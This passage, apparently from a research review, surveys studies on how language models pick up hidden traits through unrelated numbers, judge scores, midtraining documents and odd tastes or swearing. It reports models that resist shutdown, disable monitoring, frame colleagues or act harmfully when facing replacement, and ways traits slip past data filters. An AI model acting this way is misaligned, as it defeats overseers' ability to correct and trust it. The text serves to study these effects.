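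The correction does not affect another of Nief and colleagues' findings. A wolf preference that Qwen learned under its default system prompt appeared in 50.4% of answers under that prompt but only 12.9% with no system prompt, which again looks like conditionalization. When they instead trained and tested the same model with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, the rate reached 97.9%. Feng and colleagues found that many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word but still mentioned the teacher's animal in replies to everyday requests, so an experimenter who asked only the direct question would have missed the trait.

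### Traces left in the optimizer

Most of these studies train with AdamW, an optimizer that keeps a running average of recent gradients for each parameter, called the first moment:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

Here g is the newest gradient and β is often 0.9. Each update follows the average, so a batch of numbers from a teacher that prefers owls keeps influencing the student for a while after it is removed from the training data.

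Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, tested how much optimizer state matters to this transfer. Xu trained one copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B on numbers from an owl-loving teacher and another on numbers from the base model, then continued training both on data from neither source. At the switch, Xu copied parts of the first model's training state into the second. Copying only the optimizer's first moment initially left the second model's parameters and outputs unchanged, but a difference appeared and grew over the next updates. Copying both the parameters and the first moment reproduced nearly the whole difference between the two models, while copying either one alone did not.

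Later training also determined which way the preference moved. Xu continued training from the same stored difference in three specially built ways. On average over seven runs, the log-likelihood of the owl answer relative to a reference answer changed by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658. An increase of 0.658 nearly doubles the owl's relative likelihood (e^0.658 ≈ 1.93). Cat, red, blue and oak teachers produced the same ordering of averages, but the results were statistically clearer for some than for others. Ordinary training could also reverse the effect. Of 42 continuations with randomly ordered data, 29 turned the stored difference into a stronger owl preference and 13 into a weaker one.

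Xu followed small models for only a handful of updates after the switch, and the first moment, the optimizer's running average of gradients, fades quickly. The result therefore does not show that a preference can persist in an optimizer for long. Subliminal learning also does not require a first moment. Blank and colleagues had argued that it needs an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW, but Feng's and Tang's groups both obtained it with plain gradient descent, which stores no running averages. When a colour or owl preference is used as a probe, a single test at the end of training can give a misleading answer if the model will be trained further.

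### Preferences that pass through a judge's scores

In the experiments so far, the student learns from a teacher's text or probabilities. The students in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) received much less information. They trained only on their own writing, and a judge model gave each piece a single score.

The students were small Llama and Qwen models that wrote eight lists of invented syllables or numbers for each prompt. The judge was usually the student's own base model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to it, and training made lists with above-average scores more likely. A comparison run started from the same parameters but used a judge that preferred a different animal, such as a tiger instead of an elephant.

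The researchers tested 48 combinations of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Two combinations failed a check on the quality of the lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal by a statistically clear amount, and one more came close. Six of these 18 used lists of numbers, which contain no letters of any animal's name. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges, the transfer disappeared.

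But the shifts were tiny. A score of 0.035 on their scale means the relative likelihood of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the two students. In four of the successful combinations, the share of sampled answers naming the judge's animal changed by less than 0.2 percentage points.

Kim and Choi explain the pattern of successes with an approximation. One update changes the student's preference by an amount roughly proportional to

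Σ A(c) k(c),

summed over the student's attempts c. A(c) is how far the judge scored an attempt above the average of its group. k(c) is how much more probable the attempt becomes when the student's preference shifts towards the judge's animal. The preference passes on only if the judge favours the particular lists that are linked to that preference inside the student. Judges from the other model family had clear favourites among the lists, but they were different lists, and the researchers detected no transfer.

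Their other controls raise doubts about whether a "preference" is being passed on. Judges of syllables favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. Judges of numbers favoured larger or smaller ones depending on the animal, and changing "You love" to "You hate" left most of these biases in place. When the researchers retested six combinations with new wordings, love transferred in five, hatred in three and a neutral mention in two. Much of the effect therefore came from the animal's name in the prompt. When both prompts named the same two animals and only the liking was reversed ("You like sloths. You dislike lemurs."), the difference between the judges' scores fell to a fifth or less.

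This control would be worth copying in other studies. The prompts "You love owls" and "You love cats" differ in both the preference and the word, so comparing them alone can't show whether the student received the preference or the word.

Kim and Choi applied the same analysis to traits that are not neutral, comparing rude judges with polite ones and harsh judges with gentle ones, and testing judges that favoured persuasive answers. They report that undesirable traits passed into the students' answers, and that measurements of the judge and student before training indicated where this would happen. Rudeness can show in almost any reply, whereas a favourite animal shows only when the subject comes up, so a small shift in rudeness may be easier to notice. The result extends the finding to traits that are not neutral, but doesn't establish that they transfer more easily than neutral ones.

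### Banning the carrier

If a trait passes through particular numbers, a developer might try to ban them. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that the trait often then turned up in other numbers. They compared a teacher prompted to have the trait with a neutral teacher, banned the character that the first teacher overused most, and repeated the comparison. For example, a Qwen teacher prompted to love slugs wrote slightly more numbers with 8 as the second digit than the neutral teacher did. After these were banned, it overused 3 as the third digit, and after those were banned too, it overused 8 as the third digit.

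The researchers tested eight animals and eight emotions in six formats on two models, for a total of 192 combinations. In 102 of them, banning one overused character led to another. This never happened in 24 comparison runs with neutral prompts. The length of the resulting chain depended on the trait. In Qwen's number lists, the snail prompt produced a chain of at least 16 overused characters, while the loris prompt produced only two.

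In a harsher version, the researchers banned every digit but still asked the model to list numbers. The snail teacher then began to write "snail", which made up 1.9% of its list items. When the researchers banned the name, fragments such as "sna" made up 2.6%, and when they also banned its first three letters, two-letter fragments made up 2.4%. By contrast, teachers that had learned their animal through fine-tuning overused no characters in their numbers by the same test, and their trait appeared mainly as the first fragment of the animal's name.

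Bans reduced the student's learning of the trait more than the balloon comparison suggests. The widest ban left the difference between a raven teacher's and a snail teacher's character frequencies at 81% of its original size, but cut the transfer to a student to a quarter. The difference in character frequencies is therefore a poor guide to how much a student will learn. The researchers also found the small group of components that writes the trait into the teacher's output. Replacing the activity of these components while the teacher generated ordinary numbers halved the transfer, but doing the same to randomly chosen components had no detectable effect.

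Teachers wrote larger numbers for larger and faster animals. The same two researchers had found in their experiments with judges that a judge's preference for large numbers did not follow the animals' real sizes, so the link between number size and animal size seems to vary between models. Differences in number size did not explain the transfer, which was unchanged when the raven and snail teachers' numbers had the same average size.

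### Results that depend on the animal

An owl, an eagle and a dolphin look interchangeable to a person. The experiments often treat them differently, and they don't agree on which ones work:

| Animal | Evidence of transfer | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Owl | More than 60% of answers in the original number experiment | No significant effect through paraphrased text |
| Dolphin | Up 19.1 points through paraphrased text | No effect through numbers at any LoRA rank in Nief and colleagues' tests |
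| Elephant | Up 2.6 points through paraphrased text | Named less often than in the control in van der Weijden and colleagues' tests |
| Dog | Transfers through numbers in Feng and colleagues' tests | Named less often than in the control in van der Weijden and colleagues' tests |

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), teacher models paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals. The students' preference for eagles rose by 11.1 points and their preference for wolves by 2.1.

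Some of these contradictions probably come from the training settings. After tuning the learning rate at each rank, Feng and colleagues transferred preferences for both dogs and dolphins in the same Qwen model that had failed with these animals elsewhere. Blank and colleagues' Qwen student did not acquire a peacock preference after two passes through the data, but did after ten. How well a preference for an animal transfers depends on the combination of model, kind of text and settings, so a general list of good and bad animals would be a mistake.

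Passing on a preference for one animal can also change a student's preference for similar ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how data from a teacher with one trait changed a student's liking for others, and found clusters of related traits. Students sometimes came to prefer something close to the teacher's favourite. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine, and that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. A search for "dragonfly" would count the bee answers as failures. Two closely related animals therefore make a poor matched pair, because each may raise the rate at which students choose the other.

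Animals can still serve as probes when the training text names them openly, as it did in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. The differences matter most when the signal is weak and hidden, because a familiar name, a few shared letters or a slight bias towards large numbers can then affect the result as much as the effect under study. Researchers have tested colours and trees much less. Transfer of these preferences is well established in small models, but nobody has compared enough colours to say whether blue would pass through unrelated data as readily as green or orange.

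## How documents attach a wider meaning to a neutral behaviour

A taste that looks neutral to a person may not be neutral to a model, because the text the model was trained on can give that taste a wider meaning. In two 2026 studies, researchers wrote documents that deliberately tied a harmless behaviour to another trait. They then fine-tuned a model on the behaviour alone and checked whether the other trait appeared too.

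### One taste in cheese, two sets of values

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on chats in which it prefers cream cheese to Brie. The model might learn only that preference. It might also come to prefer cheap things, or American things, since cream cheese is both. Nothing in the chats favours one of these lessons over the others.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity to test a new training method. A model spec describes how a developer wants its model to behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model learns to predict further documents. The researchers wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, one explaining them by affordability and the other by pro-America values. They generated a varied set of documents discussing each spec and trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each set.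 Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats, which state preferences without giving reasons.

The tests covered subjects other than cheese. The copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible options in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the pro-America documents endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds. They also tested copies trained on the documents and general instruction data but not on the cheese chats, and these showed the new values less strongly.

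The documents changed the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a taste for cream cheese is for different characters. Once a model has been trained on documents saying that an assistant likes cream cheese because it is cheap, each chat in which the assistant favours cream cheese becomes evidence of thrift. But cream cheese was already associated with being cheap and with being American, so the documents may have strengthened one of these associations instead of creating a new one.

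There is also a simpler way for the documents to work. They describe the assistant that the model is about to become, so a model could pick up pro-America values from them directly, with no help from the cheese. To show that the documents changed what the cheese chats taught, a researcher needs all four combinations of documents and chats. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained all four for each value on six models. They then calculated

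interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T measures how strongly a model shows the value. With invented figures, suppose a model gives pro-America answers 20% of the time with neither kind of training, 25% with cheese only, 40% with documents only and 60% with both. Separately, the cheese adds 5 points and the documents add 20, which would bring the total to 45%. The remaining 15 points are the interaction, the part that appears only when the model has read the documents and then trained on the cheese.

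Their results were mixed:

| Model | Interaction for affordability | Interaction for pro-America values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Six of the twelve values are clearly above zero, and Gemma's pro-America value is just above it. The other five are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model, from the family Li and colleagues used, linked the cheese to America but not to affordability, and Mistral Nemo did the opposite.

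Even a positive interaction can be misleading. OLMo's interaction was +0.092, yet its pro-America score was lower with documents and cheese than with documents alone. The cheese chats must have lowered the score even more in the copy that wasn't trained on the documents. So the documents seem to have reduced an unwanted side effect of the cheese training, which most readers wouldn't describe as cheese becoming a sign of patriotism.

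This reproduction was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code was unavailable, and it used one training run per condition. It doesn't refute the original result, which rests on four seeds, but it makes it hard to believe that documents reliably control what a model learns from a neutral taste. It also suggests that much of the change in values came from the documents themselves.

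### Fictitious characters with two habits

Hahm and colleagues avoided both problems. They linked behaviours with little or no obvious connection, and their documents were about fictitious characters, not the assistant. Their work builds on *Taken out of context* by Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), the source of the Pangolin experiment mentioned earlier. In that study, GPT-3 trained on paraphrased descriptions of fictitious chatbots performed the described tasks 17% of the time when prompted with a chatbot's name, compared with about 2% for a model without this training. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned the model on one of the character's habits instead of prompting it with the name, then looked for the other habit.

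They invented three characters. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics and quantum computing in order to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science in the manner of a friendly rubber duck and urges people to drop their human friends. For each character, the experiment had three steps:

1. Have a language model write 1,000 documents about the character, in forms such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. Mix them with an equal amount of ordinary web text, and train the model to predict all of it.
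2. Fine-tune the model on 1,000 questions and answers that show only the first habit, such as naming the owl as its favourite animal.
3. Ask about the second habit, for example by asking for its favourite tree.

After all three steps, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B both showed the second habit, at rates between 23% and 93% depending on the model and character. Models given only the documents or only the fine-tuning showed it 0% of the time. When two other judge models rescored the same answers, the rates were between 25% and 93%. The researchers call such a link a behavioural coupling.

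The zero after reading is the most important result for anyone choosing a probe, because the documents had changed what a love of owls implied, yet a test of the model's current habits would have found nothing. Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how this can happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that after reading about Acaciawl the model assigns odds of one in a million to speaking as Acaciawl rather than as an ordinary assistant. Acaciawl always names the owl as its favourite animal, while an ordinary assistant does so one time in twenty. Each training example that names the owl then multiplies the odds by 20, so five examples multiply them by 3.2 million and bring them to about 3 to 1 in favour of Acaciawl. The examples fit an ordinary assistant that has learned to like owls equally well, which may be why the second habit often did not appear in every answer.

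If this explanation is roughly right, training on a different favourite animal should not have the same effect. The researchers tested this on Qwen with the cat and eagle alternatives described earlier, and with similar ones for the other two characters:

| Character | First habit | Second habit | Rate of second habit after training on an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves owls | Loves acacias | Cats 0%, eagles 9% |
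| Quanquer | Interested in quantum physics and computing | Wants to subjugate humanity | Artificial intelligence 0%, chemistry 10% |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Discourages human friendships | Classroom teacher 0%, Mickey Mouse 4% |

Qwen's rates were between 49% and 93% with the intended first habit. The coupling therefore depends on the particular behaviour and is not a general result of more fine-tuning. Acaciawl is weaker evidence for this because the instructions for its documents included the rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree, so the researchers had partly written the selectivity into the text. The instructions for Quanquer and Ducky contain no such rule about chemistry or Mickey Mouse, yet the rates there were just as low.

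The link can also work in only one direction. Training on a love of acacias made Qwen name the owl in 100% of answers, and training on the wish to subjugate humanity made it say it was interested in quantum research in 97%. But training it to discourage friendships never produced Ducky, the rubber duck. The researchers suggest this is because the training answers discouraged friendships in plain prose. This makes good sense by Bayes' rule, since Ducky would probably have quacked in its answers, and a thousand plain answers are therefore strong evidence that the speaker is someone else.

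### Links through a third behaviour

Two behaviours can become coupled even if no document mentions them together. For each character, Hahm and colleagues added 1,000 documents that tied its second habit to a third. In these documents, the favourite city of acacia lovers is Gumi, in South Korea, and beings who want to conquer humanity want a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) around Polaris. An assistant that wants the user to itself recommends whisky as a birthday present for school classmates, hoping to cause trouble between friends.

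They then fine-tuned Qwen on the first habit only. The third habit appeared in 100% of answers for Acaciawl, 71% for Quanquer and 64% for Ducky. Neither the documents alone nor the fine-tuning alone produced any of it. A judge model checked all 8,098 documents in the three datasets, including the web text, and found none that described the first and third habits as belonging to the same character.

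The researchers do not report one useful control, a copy trained only on the new documents, with no link between owls and acacias, and then trained to love owls. Gumi is the only city the invented documents praise, so a model that has just started to state favourites might name it for that reason alone. The low rates after training on cats and eagles make this less likely, but those tests measured the second habit, not the third.

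### Drawing out a coupling and suppressing it

A system prompt, like fine-tuning, can reveal a coupling. Hahm and colleagues gave models that had read the documents a system prompt asking for the first habit, such as a strong preference for owls. The second habit then appeared in 56% of answers for Acaciawl, 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky, averaged over three wordings of the prompt. It never appeared when they gave the same prompts to models that had not read the documents. The wording made a large difference. For Quanquer, one prompt produced the second habit in 62% of answers and another in 21%.

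Adding a steering vector for the first habit to the model's internal activity also produced the second habit, in 60%, 90% and 70% of answers for the three characters. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, with ten answers for each, so they probably overstate the typical effect. To test whether the vectors for the two habits simply overlapped, the researchers removed from the first vector any part that pointed along the second. The second habit still appeared in 70%, 80% and 60% of answers, so the link between the habits is more than a shared direction that this method can find.

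To suppress a coupling, the researchers used unlearning, which trains a model to make certain answers less likely. Their method, negative preference optimization, minimises

L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]).

Here y is an unwanted answer to question x, π is its probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability before unlearning began. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as the unwanted answer becomes less probable. It also changes the model less once the answer is much less probable than it was at the start, which helps prevent damage from excessive unlearning.

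The researchers applied this to 1,000 examples of each second habit before fine-tuning on the first. The models still learned the first habit, at 98% to 100%, while the second stayed at 0%. The method works only if someone already knows which behaviour to suppress. The result also doesn't show that the link had gone. A model that has learned never to name the acacia as its favourite tree might still have taken on Acaciawl's character. One way to find out would be to test for a third habit, such as the love of Gumi.

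### How well the meaning survives later training

The fine-tuning data in these experiments did not determine the second habit, since answers about favourite animals give no hint about trees. Baines and colleagues studied data that does contain a hint. They invented a shipping world in which a model assigns crews to voyages, and wrote documents in which dispatchers either follow a fairness charter or minimise cost. They then fine-tuned models on 8,192 assignments in which both rules pick the same crew.

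When the rules later disagreed, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on documents about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if it had been trained on documents about cost. This is a cleaner demonstration than the cheese because the charter is fictional. But when the researchers replaced only 164 of the examples, 2% of the total, with ones that favoured the opposite rule, these rates fell to 13% and 46%. In ordinary conversation, the charter model trained on the altered data still explained and endorsed the charter about as often as the one trained on the original data, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

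Documents can still partly counteract contrary examples. Li and colleagues designed their method to improve models' behaviour, and used it to reduce harmful actions by an email agent that learns it may be replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, training on documents and then fine-tuning cut the rate of these actions from 68% to 5%. When Baines and colleagues rebuilt this experiment and made 2% of the fine-tuning answers contradict the spec, the rate rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% without the documents.

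The size of the effect also depends on the kind of later training. In the shipping world, a Gemma model trained on documents about the charter followed it 34 percentage points more often than a control after supervised fine-tuning, but only 8 points more often after reinforcement learning without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a similar weakening in a model about the size of o4-mini. OpenAI trained two copies on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well or badly. The copies differed on questions closely related to the documents, but after reasoning training they scored about the same on most tests of realistic conversations and tasks.

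O'Brien and colleagues used a newly invented token to mark the special mode in which AI systems misbehave. The token had even less prior meaning than the fictional charter, since it meant nothing until the model was trained on the documents. After fine-tuning on bad advice in that mode, the model gave bad advice outside it 21% of the time. A control model trained with the same prompts but no documents did so 49% of the time, so the prompts did little without the documents (though the control spelled the marker with ordinary tokens). The new meaning was not very robust. The model was misaligned more often on prompts that resembled the training prompts, and the benefit did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

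### Consequences for a haiku or colour probe

Whether writing haiku is a neutral behaviour for a model depends on its training history. Suppose one model was trained on many stories about a charming fraudster who speaks in haiku, and another was trained on none. Fine-tuning both on haiku about cooking might make only the first more deceptive, and a researcher who used that model would conclude that training on verse harms honesty. Associations that models already have from pretraining could have the same effect, even though nobody planted them.

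Confirming that the original model almost never writes haiku and behaves well, which is the usual check, would not catch a hidden coupling between haiku and another trait. Hahm and colleagues' models passed that kind of test perfectly. A better check, which requires no training, is to tell the original model to answer in haiku, or to mention blue, and then measure its honesty, ability and any other trait the experiment depends on. The check needs several wordings, given how much the results for Quanquer varied, and a matching set of prompts for another colour or verse form. Finding no change in these traits would lower the risk of a hidden coupling but not rule it out, since fine-tuning may reveal links that prompts do not.

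Searching the training data is a weaker safeguard. If some documents link blue to a fictional political party and others link that party to lying, a search for documents that mention both blue and dishonesty would miss the connection.

Couplings are selective, so training separate copies of the model on different colours can also expose a hidden link. Repeating the comparison on another developer's model would help further, although models trained on much of the same web text may share the link.

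The content of the fine-tuning answers probably matters too. An answer that mentions blue and also gives careful, honest advice is evidence against a careless or dishonest character, just as Ducky's plain prose was evidence against a duck. The shipping experiment suggests that a few such answers can override what a model has read. The colour has another advantage over the haiku here, because a haiku leaves little room to show care.

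In Hahm and colleagues' experiments, documents about one character made up half of the text in the last stage before fine-tuning. A few stories scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining text may have far less effect, and the researchers leave that question to future work.

Researchers could also use planted couplings to check whether their tests work. A researcher could give one copy of a model documents in which people who mention blue are careless with arithmetic, give another copy unrelated documents, and train both to mention blue. If the arithmetic test finds no difference between the two, either the documents failed to create the link or the test is too weak to detect it. To distinguish these, the researcher could ask the first copy what people who mention blue are like. If it describes them as careless but its scores are no different, either the habit failed to bring out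 the carelessness or the test missed it. A sensible third check would be to prompt the model openly for careless arithmetic and see whether the test detects it.

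## Harmless tastes and styles that change a model's character

A language model can also learn from ordinary writing to associate a harmless habit with broader traits, without a researcher teaching it the link. People often treat tastes, manners and turns of phrase as clues to someone's character, and a model's training text is full of such judgements. Researchers have made models hostile, partisan or Victorian by training them on bad taste, crude answers and old names for birds.

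### Unpopular tastes in art and music

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies or cheating at tasks were far more willing than ordinary models to say what art they liked. They also tended to like things that most people dislike. This led Woodruff to wonder whether training a model on bad taste would make it misaligned.

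Woodruff picked some unpopular preferences in music, architecture, visual art and atmosphere, and asked Claude Sonnet 4 for more. In each training example, a user asks an open question, such as what kind of music the model likes, and the model names something like out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompts used to write the data never mentioned harm, and the answers don't disobey the user or hurt anyone. After being fine-tuned on these examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time to questions from the original insecure-code study.

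The main control used popular preferences, stated in the same contexts and with the same force. Training on these caused notably less misalignment, so stating opinions is not the main cause. Woodruff also made four datasets with longer answers, in which the model explained its taste. The tastes were popular or unpopular, and expressed strongly or mildly. Unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when the model expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results also held for Qwen2.5-32B. Misaligned models supplied only the names of a few disliked things, and the effect appeared in two unrelated base models, so the effect is unlikely to be subliminal learning.

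Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes with five random seeds. They averaged four measures: the usual free-form questions, a test of truthfulness, and two scenarios in which a model can disable its monitoring or frame a colleague. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is worst, the average rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Further training the model on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge or recognising its own summaries lowered the average to between 0.05 and 0.08. They did not train a model on popular tastes, so the results confirm that the effect is large but not that unpopularity causes it.

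They also trained a model with an inoculation prompt that described a malicious assistant, and mixed in answers in which a model talks about itself. The trained model still had unpopular tastes in art, but its misalignment was negligible. A model can therefore learn such tastes with almost no misalignment, even though ordinary fine-tuning tends to teach both.

The format of the examples also affects how much misalignment they cause. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the unpopular tastes as code. The user asks for a function that returns the model's favourite kind of music, and the function returns recorder solos. They also rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as spoken advice. Misalignment fell in every case, by 52.5% on average. A researcher who had tested only the code version of the tastes would have thought them much closer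 to neutral than they are in conversation.

### Crude answers and swearing

In the comments on Woodruff's post, a reader joked that the next paper should test whether any old crap would cause misalignment, and someone soon ran the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 harmless answers to everyday questions, all involving excrement. For instance, the answer to a question about what you might find on a pavement mentions dog mess. After training on these answers, GPT-4.1 nano occasionally gave harmful replies on other subjects. These included a stated wish to hack into government systems and encouragement to a user to mix household cleaning products, which can produce toxic gas.

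The first version had no trained control. Evans pointed out that fine-tuning on benign data can by itself produce 1–2% misalignment on these questions, and suggested training another copy on the same questions with ordinary answers. The experimenter did this, and the control gave fewer harmful replies.

But the two copies did not undergo equally large changes. Training loss measures how surprising a model finds the answers it is learning, and is often given in nats. A loss of L nats means that the model gives each correct token a probability of e^−L on average (the geometric mean). The crude answers started at about 6 nats and the ordinary ones at about 3, and both ended near 1:

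| Training answers | Probability per token at the start | Probability per token at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Crude | e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.25% | e⁻¹ ≈ 37% |
| Ordinary | e⁻³ ≈ 5% | e⁻¹ ≈ 37% |

The crude answers therefore required a fall of 5 nats, while the ordinary ones required a fall of 2. The extra harm could come from the crudeness or from the larger change.

Another reader then tried even more surprising answers, which still mentioned excrement but in the language of mystical philosophy. A farmer spreading manure, for example, became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". The loss started at about 7 nats, yet misalignment was lower than with the original crude version. This was a single informal run, but it suggests that neither the subject nor the surprise is enough to explain the original result. The obvious difference is that the new answers sound like a mystic rather than a lout.

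*Position*, which repeated the experiment on unpopular tastes, also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 answers with scatological themes. Of the trained model's coherent answers, 4.52% were misaligned. The paper gives no figure for a matched control trained on ordinary answers. It concludes only that harmless but unusual data can produce the effect, and does not explain why.

Swearing is a better test of style because it can leave the facts of an answer unchanged. In *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, the blogger megasilverfist had Llama 3.1 8B write about topics taken from Wikipedia article titles, then asked another model to add swear words without changing the facts. Two judge models filtered out rewrites that insulted the reader or added speculation, which left about 2,000. The blogger then trained one copy of Llama on the profane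 answers and another on the originals.

The automatic alignment scores were misleading because the judge marked down harmless answers for swearing, and did so to some extent even when told to ignore tone. The blogger read the 75 answers with the worst scores and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were merely selfish. In one of the nastier replies, the model asked the user to track down a woman who had left it. More often it was rude to a bored user, or proposed extreme redistribution of wealth when asked how it would rule the world. The comparison model gave no malicious answers.

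The blogger concluded that the model had taken on the character of someone who swears a lot, which is much less sinister than the character produced by training on insecure code. The sample is small, and readers can hardly judge the answers blind because the profanity reveals which model wrote them. Still, the experiment shows that changing a model's style can also change its opinions, and that a judge can exaggerate the harm because it penalises the style.

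### Old bird names and Israeli dishes

Fine-tuning a model on a small habit can cause changes other than misalignment. In the bird-name experiment mentioned earlier, from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which it names a bird by a term used in the nineteenth century but not today. The model then miscounted the American states and described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

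They obtained similar results with other datasets. When they trained a model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, it answered as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. When they trained it to name only Israeli dishes when asked for food, its answers to political questions favoured Israel. In that model, features related to Israel in general had become more active, but features for Israeli food had not. The researchers repeated some of these experiments on open models.

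They explain the bird result with Bayes' rule. A modern assistant would almost never answer only with archaic bird names, so the examples favour a nineteenth-century speaker. But they fit a speaker who is old-fashioned about everything and one who is old-fashioned only about birds equally well. The likelihood ratio between these two is 1, so which one the model adopts depends on its earlier training. That training included many nineteenth-century authors, and presumably none who were old-fashioned only about birds.

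A general change may also be easier for the training process to find. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) reports that for harmful datasets, the general solution is more stable and more efficient than one confined to the subject of the training data. The researchers behind the bird experiment admit that they came up with their explanation after seeing the result, and they don't offer a way to predict a new dataset's effects.

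Their most alarming dataset consists of 90 harmless facts that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single fact identifies Hitler, yet a model trained on all of them adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. Bayes' rule again suggests why. If the facts were independent and each were twice as likely to be true of Hitler as of someone else (an invented figure), together they would multiply the odds that the person is Hitler by 2⁹⁰, which is more than 10²⁷. Checking each example separately for neutrality would miss this, because the facts identify Hitler only in combination.

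### How well people can spot a hidden meaning

People's tastes also go with their other traits. In *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, the blogger guive notes that you can predict with some accuracy from an American's politics whether they prefer Starbucks or Dunkin' Donuts, and that musical taste goes with social class. A model trained on human writing can learn such correlations and infer politics from coffee, even though nothing about coffee is inherently liberal or conservative. According to guive, this is why Claude, which Anthropic trained to be helpful, honest and harmless, has the tastes of a liberal professional from Berkeley, including a favourite café. The evidence for that is anecdotal, but for personality traits, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* finds that correlations known from human psychology partly predict which traits change together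 in fine-tuned models (a correlation of about 0.32).

Even a designer who knows the culture may not notice such connections in advance. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for datasets that look ordinary but teach an unrelated behaviour. They found 6,575 of them for eight behaviours, including threatening the user, resisting shutdown and acting distressed. One dataset contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

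The researchers showed 64 of these datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of the eight behaviours each would produce. Many datasets produce several, so a random guess would be right half the time. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 86%, though many of its correct answers came from choosing resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets produced.

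The researchers searched for datasets whose hidden effects judges would miss, so these datasets are not typical. Many of the effects were small, and some did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training. We therefore can't infer from the study how often ordinary datasets have hidden effects. But it is good evidence that even experts can't reliably tell whether a dataset is neutral by looking at it.

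### Four explanations for misalignment from harmless data

One explanation is that the model infers an edgy or hostile speaker. Someone who answers a polite question about music by praising out-of-tune recorders may be trying to annoy people, and might also say something nasty about ruling the world. The popular-taste control supports this explanation, as does the mystical manure result, where the subject stayed the same and the speaker changed. It would also explain why rewriting tastes as code weakens the effect, since a value returned by a function is weaker evidence of anybody's character. Vetter and colleagues found that training on harmful data strengthened internal features for sarcasm and jailbroken personas, though they did not test unpopular tastes.

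However, Woodruff's mild, well-explained preferences still caused misalignment, though they don't sound especially provocative. Tagade and colleagues also doubt that the model adopts one coherent villain persona. They asked their misaligned models "Who are you?" 100 times each, and most gave dozens of different kinds of answer and often failed to name their developer. They think that training destabilises the Assistant rather than replacing it. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise proposes that the model's system of characters partly collapses, in addition to any shift towards darker ones. Li, Dai and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave the most harmful answers to questions that resembled the training data, whereas models that were simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. The result for the trained models is hard to reconcile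 with a complete change of character, but it would fit a hostile persona that appears mainly in settings similar to the training data.

A second explanation is that models associate strange answers with unaligned ones. Recent models have been trained on so many chatbot transcripts that an answer no chatbot would normally give may suggest a jailbroken one. This would be a problem for toy probes, because arbitrary habits are strange by design. The explanation fits the pattern that secure code and popular tastes cause little trouble while insecure code and unpopular tastes cause more. It fits less well with the mystical answers, which were the most surprising of all, or with the bird names, which made the model speak like someone from a particular century and not just like someone generally bad.

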